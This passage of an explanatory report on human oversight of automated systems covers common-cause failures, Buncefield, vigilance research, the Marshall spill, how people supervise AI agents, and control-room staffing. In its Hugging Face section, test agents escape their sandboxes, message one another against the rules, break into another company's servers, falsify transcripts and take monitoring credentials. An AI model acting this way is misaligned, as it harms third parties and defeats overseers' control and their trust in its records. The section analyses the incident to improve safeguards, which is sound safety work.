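However, the valves might share a power supply, a sensor or a technician who sets both of them wrongly. When one cause disables several protections at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose 10% of each valve's failures have a cause that disables both valves. The chance that neither works is then:

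0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

This is roughly 1 in 1,000, about ten times the figure for independent valves. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so a third valve of the same kind would hardly help. The works would gain more by giving the second valve its own sensor and power supply, buying it from another manufacturer and having a different technician set it up.

The 10% is an assumption, and the actual figure is hard to measure at a single site because double failures are rare. Planners can still calculate how much the result depends on it. If half the failures have a shared cause, the two valves fail together about once in 200 demands, which is only half the failure rate of one valve.

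Buncefield's three level alarms all took their readings from one gauge, so when it stuck, none of them sounded. The switch had its own mechanism and was officially called "independent", but it and the gauge could still fail from a common cause that doesn't appear on a wiring diagram. Motherwell had installed the switch and also maintained the gauge, and the same managers failed to follow up problems with either.

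The Competent Authority notes that the unreliable gauge made the site more dependent on the switch, while the disabled switch made it more dependent on the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005, about once a week. If one in ten such failures had gone unnoticed long enough to require the switch, the switch would have been needed about five times a year. Even a properly working switch that failed once in 100 demands would then have allowed an overflow about once every 20 years. A device that is adequate for rare emergencies may be inadequate if staff use it to make up for equipment that keeps breaking.

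### Who learns that it did not work?

The supervisors at Buncefield knew the gauge was unreliable. They sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in Motherwell. One supervisor asked for a back-up switch. Supervisors also kept an alarm clock in the control room to remind them of events on one pipeline and, occasionally, that a tank was nearly full.

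The operations manager did not know how often the gauge had failed. Staff had an electronic defect log but did not use it consistently, especially for faults they could clear quickly. Shift handovers were short and unpaid, and the handover form covered only one of the three pipelines. Each supervisor could therefore treat a stuck gauge as a minor nuisance, while nobody with the authority to take the tank out of use saw that the gauge was sticking every week.

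The equipment could have made the failure more obvious. Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm if the level reading stayed still while the tank was supposed to be filling. On the night of the accident, the single screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was behind several others. Shortly before the explosion, the flow through its pipeline also rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

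At the invented works, the on-call engineer needs to learn that the valve is broken before an overdose. An alert sent when the valve fails to close is too late, because the overdosed water reaches customers before the engineer can arrive. If the valve checks its own power, sensor and position every hour and reports a fault in the afternoon, the engineer can repair it before the operator goes home. A works that relies on remote staff therefore needs better fault detection in its protective equipment than one with an operator beside the valve.

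### What happens next?

When the chlorine valve closes, it protects customers from an overdose that someone would otherwise have to stop within 30 minutes, but it also stops the flow of treated water. If the works has ten hours' supply in storage, the engineer has plenty of time to drive in, find the cause, flush the contaminated pipe and reopen the valve. Without storage, the town runs out of water before the engineer arrives.

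An automatic response can also cause harm. At Buncefield, the fire alarm button automatically started the firefighting water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited petrol vapour that had filled the site. Starting the pump automatically makes sense during a fire, but it was dangerous before the vapour had ignited. A plan should therefore trace the effects of each automatic action until the system is safe and someone has decided that it can restart.

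### The Hugging Face incident

The same questions apply to containing AI agents, but an agent may look for a way around the barrier. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

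OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated test environments meant to keep them away from the internet and its internal systems. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the agents were also supposed to be unable to communicate with one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

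OpenAI had a security tool that watched for suspicious activity on its research systems, and other software that examined the reasoning models write as they work. That software had focused on OpenAI employees' use of coding agents, and much less on research tests like this one. OpenAI's report gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
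| 27 June | The security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
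| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | The security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, and responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the last attacker action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off access. That was about two and a half days after the agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's servers.

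OpenAI's decisive alert came more than eight days after that first theft of data, and it concerned separate actions inside OpenAI's own network that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two days before the alert, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI therefore had no warning when the sandbox failed, just as the Buncefield supervisors had no warning when the gauge stuck. In both cases, people outside the organisation saw the consequences first.

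The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI attributes the delay to weekend staffing. The alert of 19 July arrived on a Sunday, and OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests that day, about five and a half hours later.

### Warnings without a decision to stop

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack. People investigated it and correctly identified its source, so neither the tool nor a lack of staff explains why the run continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

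The responders may have had a reasonable explanation for what they saw, because a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, and an alert traced to such a test is easy to dismiss. Another team had seen agents communicating in May, but when responders repaired the service in early July, the incident leaders did not realise this was happening or why it mattered. The responders needed those earlier observations and a clear rule for when to stop a test, which adding another person to the on-call rota would not have provided.

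The timeline depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of its actions. METR spent six days at the company and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, but its agreement excluded assessing how effective the safeguards and OpenAI's investigation were. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, and warns that they made errors. Its evidence about what the agents in the transcripts did is therefore stronger than the evidence about why people at OpenAI responded as they did.

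### Why the layers failed together

OpenAI's separate sandboxes depended on a shared internal service that supplied software packages, so they were less independent than their number suggested. OpenAI's report concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that nobody should assume any one of them is fully reliable.

Switching off the hacking filters also made containment depend more on the sandbox. Testing maximum ability is a good reason to switch them off, but the other protections then have to be stronger than usual. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when they ran with the instructions and software used in its commercial products. These results suggest that the missing protections mattered, although OpenAI designed the experiments after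 it knew what had gone wrong.

The test increased the demands on the sandbox. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them may have been impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent with no legitimate solution had more reason to look for another route. Removing any impossible tasks would have reduced the number of attempts to get past the sandbox, just as repairing the Buncefield gauge would have reduced the demands on the switch.

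A probability of failure on demand is hard to apply to this kind of barrier. A valve does not become more likely to fail because the water is searching for a weakness. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in its sandbox. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 70%:

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70

A barrier that holds in a few trials may fail when an organisation runs thousands of agents against it, because an agent that gets past it can help the others if they can communicate. A more capable model may also make last year's trials irrelevant.

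Monitoring also has to be independent of what it monitors. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were obvious, small-scale experiments, and METR could not rule out having missed subtler changes. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors ultimately used. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each organisation means. In either case, a reviewer should have a record that the agent cannot edit. On 19 July agents also obtained login details belonging to OpenAI's security-monitoring tool, so the tool was within reach of the systems it was monitoring.

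### What the developers changed

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of model reasoning to training and evaluations of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. It wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

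Under that last rule, responders need positive evidence that a run is safe to continue, whereas on 27 June they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. This would protect against an absent or overloaded responder, which matters most where only one person is on call.

The two half-hour limits add up to an hour. At Hugging Face, agents went from running commands on one server to high-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, so a response within an hour could have prevented much of the damage. However, the first half-hour begins only when the monitoring detects a problem, so a prompt page helps little if a failure has stayed hidden for eight days. Both limits are targets, and OpenAI's report gives no figures for how often staff meet them.

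OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents described their plans in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and METR did not check it. A stronger test would be to plant new kinds of forbidden behaviour without telling the people on call, then record how many the monitors find and how long staff take to stop them.

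OpenAI is adding decoys that trigger an alert when an agent touches them, and automated probes that test whether its controls still work. The probes are similar to a proof test of a valve, which is meant to find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. OpenAI is also building a way to stop every evaluation of a given type at once and clarifying who has authority to pause one. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that serious ones page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

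Stopping automatically when nobody answers is a good default for an AI evaluation, because a needless stop usually wastes only time and computing. The invented waterworks could adopt the same rule for ambiguous chlorine readings and close the valve if the engineer does not respond within five minutes, as long as it has enough treated water in storage. An emergency telephone service cannot do this, because stopping the service is the failure staff are trying to prevent. It would need a second route for calls already working, or someone close enough to restore the first.

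## Whether the person watching will notice

The calculations for the invented waterworks assume that an operator on site misses one overdose in ten, but nobody at the works has measured this. If operators really miss three in ten, cutting the night post would add $150,000 a year to the losses from overdoses instead of $200,000, because a post that prevents less harm costs less to give up:

0.1 × 0.5 × $5,000,000 × (0.9 − 0.3) = $150,000 a year

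The works would also be at greater risk today than its managers believe, because its night-time losses with an operator present would be $75,000 a year, three times the $25,000 they assumed. The managers need to know how well the operator notices failures before they decide whether to keep the post.

### How attention falls during a watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of long watches, after the Royal Air Force asked for help with a problem among its radar operators. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

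Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reviewed the 75 years of research that followed. Experimenters have found the fall again and again, but they still disagree about what causes it. A person who reports fewer faults late in a watch may have become worse at telling a fault from a normal reading, or merely more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false reports as well as correct ones. It measures sensitivity, the ability to tell a fault from a normal reading, as:

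*d′* = *z*(share of faults reported) − *z*(share of normal readings reported as faults)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose an operator at first reports 80% of faults and wrongly reports 5% of normal readings, which gives a *d′* of about 2.5. Later the operator reports only 70% of faults. If the rate of false reports has also dropped, to 2.5%, *d′* is still about 2.5 and the operator has only become more cautious. If that rate is still 5%, *d′* has fallen to about 2.2 and the operator has become worse at telling faults from normal readings.

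In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in many modern experiments make almost no false reports from the start, so the number can't fall further and growing caution looks like lost sensitivity. When Thomson's group added items that closely resembled the targets, people made more false reports, and the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared once the group analysed those items separately. Other researchers attribute some of the fall to lapses, when a person looks away, dozes or thinks about something else and so reports nothing. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, and think it unwarranted to deny that sensitivity ever falls.

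The dispute matters to an employer because each cause calls for a different response. Cautious staff need to know that a false report will not count against them. Staff who can't see the difference need a clearer display. Neither measure helps staff who have stopped looking, and they need an alarm or a colleague instead.

One possible explanation for why people become more cautious about reporting faults during a watch is that they start out expecting more faults than there are, then report fewer as they learn how rare faults are. If so, this is a particular problem for automated plants, because the more reliable the equipment is, the less willing the people watching it would become to report a fault.

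### When the watcher has other work

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of automation complacency, which means checking a reliable automated system less than its failures warrant. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the experiment. Participants who were not pilots used a flight simulator, keeping the aircraft on track and managing its fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. They also had to catch any engine fault that the automation missed. The automation was equally reliable throughout for some participants and varied in reliability for others.

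After about 20 minutes, people with the constantly reliable automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures. Participants had caught more than 70% of the faults when they monitored the engines by hand. When supervising the automation was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and constant reliability made no difference.

Managers who cut a crew often give the remaining watcher other duties or more systems to watch, which recreates the conditions in which detection was poor. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, point out that favouring manual work over monitoring can be rational when the automation seldom fails. If managers have an operator clear filters all night, they have in effect decided how often the operator will look at the chlorine reading, whatever the job description requires.

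Rearranging the screens is unlikely to prevent complacency. In one eye-tracking study that Merritt and colleagues cite, people who missed failures had looked less at the automated display. But two groups of researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen, and this did not eliminate complacency.

Removing other duties doesn't guarantee attention either, since Mackworth's volunteers had none and still missed signals. The engine-fault result may differ because those faults were frequent or obvious enough to keep people looking. Professionals' minds also wander when they have little to do. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which airline pilots who didn't need to interact with the automation were more prone to think about unrelated matters than to plan the rest of the flight.

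*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate this kind of disengagement from tiredness. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged each significant change it made. They waited between 8 and 92 seconds for each change. They responded about a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits than after the shortest, but their judgements were no less accurate. Neither speed nor accuracy got worse over the session, though their blinks became longer and more frequent.

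A quarter of a second would not matter at a waterworks. Missed responses are more relevant. The volunteers gave no response in about 10% of trials, but the researchers left those trials out of the analysis, so the results on speed and accuracy are little evidence of whether people notice a change. Eye movements predicted whether a response would be slow or fast at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so an employer could not rely on such an eye-tracker to identify an inattentive operator.

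### From the laboratory to the control room

Faults are far more frequent in typical laboratory watches than in real ones. Klein and Feltmate reproduce classic results from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. The invented works has one overdose in ten years, or 87,600 hours, so signals there would be about 2.6 million times rarer. No experiment can run long enough to measure detection at that rate, and extrapolating from the laboratory curve would be guesswork.

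Real operators also differ from volunteers in ways that could help them. They know the plant, the consequences are real, and they have alarms, colleagues and a telephone. Klein and Feltmate describe a long-standing conflict between realism and experimental control. Researchers need many false reports to measure sensitivity well, so they design tasks that produce them, which makes the tasks less like real watchkeeping.

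Reports from working pilots suggest that the problem isn't confined to laboratories. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of incident reports to NASA in which 77% of cases of suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable failure of vigilance. But the analysts started with cases where they already suspected over-reliance, and crews don't report ordinary flights on which they noticed everything. The figure therefore indicates what tends to go wrong in such incidents, but it doesn't measure how often crews miss something.

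### The Marshall spill

People can also notice an alarm and misunderstand it. On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. Staff were on duty throughout in the Edmonton control room that ran the line, but they failed to recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

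The pipe broke at 5:58 p.m., near the end of a planned shutdown. Alarms sounded, but pipeline pressure drops during any shutdown. The staff concluded that the oil had separated, leaving a gap of vapour in the pipe. On a control-room screen such a gap can look much like a leak, and operators close it by pumping in more oil. Early the next morning they restarted the line twice and got more alarms. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the roughly 840,000 gallons that escaped.

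Residents had been calling emergency services about the smell since the previous evening. Enbridge learned of the spill at 11:17 a.m., when a worker from a local gas utility phoned the control room. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

Extra people watching the screens would probably not have helped, because several people saw the alarms and accepted the same explanation. Enbridge had adopted a rule after a spill in 1991 that would have limited the damage. It required staff to shut a line down if they could not resolve this kind of uncertainty within ten minutes, but the board found that control-room staff had become used to not following it. If they had left the line shut until somebody inspected it, the spill would have been roughly 160,000 gallons.

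Vigilance experiments measure only whether a person reports a signal. At Marshall, the staff detected the signals but got the diagnosis wrong, so a test of a control-room crew should continue until someone has identified the fault and acted on it.

### How people supervise AI agents

Software agents give their supervisors much more to look at than a pipeline does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people oversee these agents. It uses records of whole sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other organisations had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message.

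Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can switch to full auto-approval. They can also interrupt it during a turn, which is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

| Measure | Lower experience or complexity | Higher experience or complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
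| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

Anthropic interprets these figures favourably. It thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, and that their higher rate of interruptions shows they are still paying attention. Among its own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also points out that only 0.8% of actions are irreversible and that 80% of tool calls appear to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

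The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of attention than it seems. A user who refuses a permission request has also intervened, but the refusal doesn't count as an interruption. Users who stop approving each step therefore have to interrupt to get the same effect. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the same figures by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

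Users often interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Without knowing how many turns contained a mistake, we can't tell whether users caught nearly all of the mistakes or a small fraction.

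The study has other limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic's own model, Claude, rated complexity, risk and human involvement, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting most of the underlying data. In the checks they could do, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% are probably too high. On the other hand, customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic also had the tool calls rated one at a time, so the ratings would miss harm done through a series of steps that each look harmless, and it could not always distinguish real work from tests.

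All the data come from one provider, between late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering. Programmers can check code quickly by running it, but a person supervising an agent that drafts legal advice or handles invoices has no check as quick. Anthropic warns that the shift away from approving each step may be slower or different in such fields.

### What reviewers miss

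Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They cite research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop, though they do not measure it. Developers often train models on people's responses, so careless approvals could teach a later model that the approved actions were acceptable.

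Small user studies give more direct evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three, each with 12 participants, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, employees of a large technology firm supervised the agent on several tasks at once. Among runs that did not time out or hit technical faults, participant and agent together failed on one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, although the basket on the screen held two.

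The researchers then compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary that set out what the task required. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so a tidy account of the work can make an error harder to catch.

In the last study, the team built a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement in accuracy. Even so, an organisation that judged the interface by review speed or user confidence would have considered it a clear success.

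These findings are consistent with Anthropic's figures, because a user can watch closely, interrupt often and still accept a wrong answer that looks reasonable. But the studies undermine the inference that frequent interruptions mean effective oversight, and effectiveness is what matters for a decision about staffing.

### Remedies that have evidence

Breaks are the remedy that has been studied the longest. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the fall in detections. Telling people how well they were doing could do the same, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

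Rotation gives each watcher such a break. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for people who oversee agents, though they cite no trial of it in that setting. Rotation also requires another qualified person. Staffing a second seat around the clock at the invented works would cost $500,000 a year, so the works could afford rotation only if the second person had other useful work nearby.

Planting test faults gives watchers more faults to detect and immediate feedback. Airports already do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people detected a larger share of targets when targets were more common, but also raised more false alarms. An organisation that plants faults should therefore expect more false alarms and allow time to investigate them.

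Planted faults also measure how often staff miss something. The invented works could send a false high chlorine reading to the control room while a second instrument confirmed that the water was safe. If operators missed two of 20 such tests, the best estimate would be the assumed 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 32%. To be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten, the works would need 29 successes in a row:

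0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

The tests have to look like real failures and happen at night without warning, or the results will make staff seem more attentive than they are. Staff must also treat every alarm as real until they have completed the response, because otherwise they may dismiss a real overdose as another test.

People are bad at keeping watch, and alerting them only to exceptions means they don't have to. But when failures are rare, even accurate alarms are hard to believe. Suppose an alarm checks the water 1,000 times for each real failure, detects 99% of failures and goes off wrongly in 1% of normal checks. There will be about ten false alerts for every real one, and staff will learn to expect a harmless explanation, as they did at Marshall. Requiring a second, independent sensor to agree would remove most of the false alerts, but the alarm would then miss failures that only one sensor detects.

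An agent can also raise an exception by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only when the agent recognizes its uncertainty, because it won't stop to ask about a mistake it makes confidently.

The evidence for sampling is mostly arithmetic, and the result depends on whether the reviewer recognises an error. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and ten are wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 at random and recognises every error has a 40% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who recognises half of them has a 22% chance:

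1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)^10 ≈ 0.22

If the same fault continued for ten days, the second reviewer would have a 92% chance of finding at least one example. But sampling would do little to stop a single disastrous transfer of money.

The evidence for requiring fewer but weightier approvals is also indirect. In a separate engineering post, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and calls the approach fallible. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. The time available for each request is a stronger argument. Someone with an hour a day to approve 1,000 actions has 3.6 seconds for each. If only the eight irreversible ones need approval, they have seven and a half minutes for each, enough to open the file or check the recipient. No experiment described here has shown that people use the extra time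 well, so an organisation that makes this change should plant a few bad requests and count how many are approved.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice and deal with anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

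Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Anthropic argues against a general requirement to approve every action, saying it would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports this argument.

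These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a later EU law postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The listed uses include AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, so an AI system that controlled chlorine at a European waterworks could fall under Article 14. A conventional controller that follows fixed rules would not, and neither would most coding agents.

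The Act does not set a minimum detection rate, a maximum length of watch or a number of staff. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. A waterworks could train its operator, install a stop button and write a procedure for anomalies without learning whether the operator would notice an overdose at four in the morning.

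## How many systems one person can watch

If one operator could watch eight waterworks from a shared control room, each works would pay $62,500 a year for its share of the seat instead of $500,000 for its own. That saves more than leaving a single works unstaffed at night, and somebody would still be on duty at all hours. But several sites may need the operator at once.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of automated systems one person can supervise. The measure comes from robotics, where researchers wanted one person to direct several robots. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to set it right. While one robot runs alone, the person can deal with others:

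fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The 1 is the robot that the person is attending to at the moment.

Suppose an operator can adjust several sites like the invented waterworks from one room. Each site runs for 55 minutes and then needs the operator for 5, perhaps to confirm a setting or clear a blocked filter. The formula gives 55 ÷ 5 + 1 = 12 sites.

With 12 sites, the operator would work 60 minutes in every hour, and each job would have to come up just as the previous one ended. A single six-minute job would delay all the later ones, and the operator would have no spare time to catch up. In a 2005 paper on managing teams of robots, Crandall and colleagues therefore used neglect time to find the maximum number of robots a person could handle.

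The practical limit is lower because systems spend time waiting for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the calculation for simulated drones, and the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%. The largest delays occurred when operators lost track of the situation and didn't realise that a drone needed attention. Even when operators had to handle only exceptions, capacity was 36% lower than the simple formula predicted. A cut of that size would reduce the 12 waterworks to fewer than eight, although simulated drones are only a rough guide to pumps and dosers.

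The formula is least useful for very reliable systems. A site that needs five minutes of attention once in 30 days has a fan-out of 8,641. An operator might have time for that many sites on an average day, but the formula doesn't include the response window or how many sites might fail at once.

### Waiting in a queue

A simple queue calculation shows what happens below the limit. It assumes that requests arrive at random, at a steady average of one per site per hour, and that one site's request makes another's no more likely. Jobs average five minutes, but many are shorter and a few are much longer (an exponential distribution). One operator takes the requests in order and never leaves the room. Then:

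average wait = share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy) × average job

With eight sites the operator is busy for 40 minutes in the hour, or two thirds of the time, and a request waits 10 minutes on average:

0.667 ÷ 0.333 × 5 = 10 minutes

| Sites | Operator busy | Average wait before the operator starts | Requests still unfinished after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 2.5 minutes | 2% |
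| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 5% |
| 8 | 67% | 10 minutes | 14% |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 37% |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 61% |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

Going from eight sites to ten increases the work by a quarter but makes the average wait two and a half times as long. Idle time keeps the queue short, though a manager who sees an operator idle for a third of the shift may take it as room for more sites.

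The figures somewhat overstate the wait if a site that is already waiting can't make a second request. In that case, the average wait for eight sites falls to about five minutes. At a real waterworks, a second fault could well develop while the first is waiting, so the higher figure is safer for planning.

Most requests are also far less urgent than an overdose. If the operator always takes a chlorine alarm next, the only wait is for the current job to end, which takes a little over three minutes on average. This works only if the alarm distinguishes an overdose from a blocked filter and the operator looks at new alarms while working on something else.

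Priorities don't help when every site has the same emergency. A regional power cut or a faulty software update could trigger calls from all eight sites at once. If each job takes five minutes, the last site waits 35 minutes before the operator starts on it, which is longer than the 30-minute response window. The sixth job ends just as the window closes, so one operator can reliably handle only five such calls.

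Two operators could split the eight sites and finish in 20 minutes. Two seats would cost each works $125,000 a year, still a quarter of what it pays now. On an ordinary day each operator would be busy for a third of the time, so cutting the second seat would look like an obvious way to save money.

Sharing an operator among several systems is much safer when each system can wait a long time for a response. *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020) describes plans for operators to supervise several small nuclear reactors from one control room. Designers intend to make these reactors passively safe. If a reactor does stay safe while it waits for the operator's attention, the delay costs money but doesn't endanger anyone. The invented waterworks could get some of the same benefit from the shut-off valve and stored water discussed earlier.

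### Alarm rates and alarm floods

Process plants have long used rules of thumb for the workload of one control-room operator. One rule counts control loops. A control loop is a sensor, a controller and a device such as a valve that together hold one quantity steady. *Accurately Determine Console Operator Workload*, a Chemical Processing article by two consultants who carry out staffing studies, gives the usual limit as about 200 loops per operator, or 280 at most. The consultants searched the literature and found no study supporting this limit.

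Counting loops also gives easy and hard work the same weight. Holding the level in a storage tank takes far less attention than controlling a reactor's temperature. A unit that draws from one tank and fills another is easier to run than one that takes hot material directly from the unit before it, because problems in that unit affect the next one immediately. The consultants therefore score the equipment, the links between units and the quality of the control system, then examine training, procedures and communication.

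One refinery the consultants studied could safely cut its console operators by 30%, more than its managers had expected. Another wanted to halve its own number. Its planned workload was no higher than other plants were handling, but its training, procedures and teamwork had serious gaps, so the managers set out to fix those first. The consultants sell the method and chose both examples, so the cases illustrate the method but don't test it.

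The number of alarms is a closer measure of what the operator has to respond to. The two standard guides are EEMUA 191, from a British-based association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA 191 rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2 puts the acceptable average at about 150 alarms a day for each operator and the most an operator can manage at about 300, or roughly two every ten minutes.

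Both guides treat bursts of alarms separately. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and recommends that floods take up less than 1% of the time. One fault can cause a flood because its effects set off other alarms, as when a stopped pump leads to low flow, low pressure and a rising tank level. The Chemical Processing consultants warn that a badly designed system can produce thousands of alarms within minutes.

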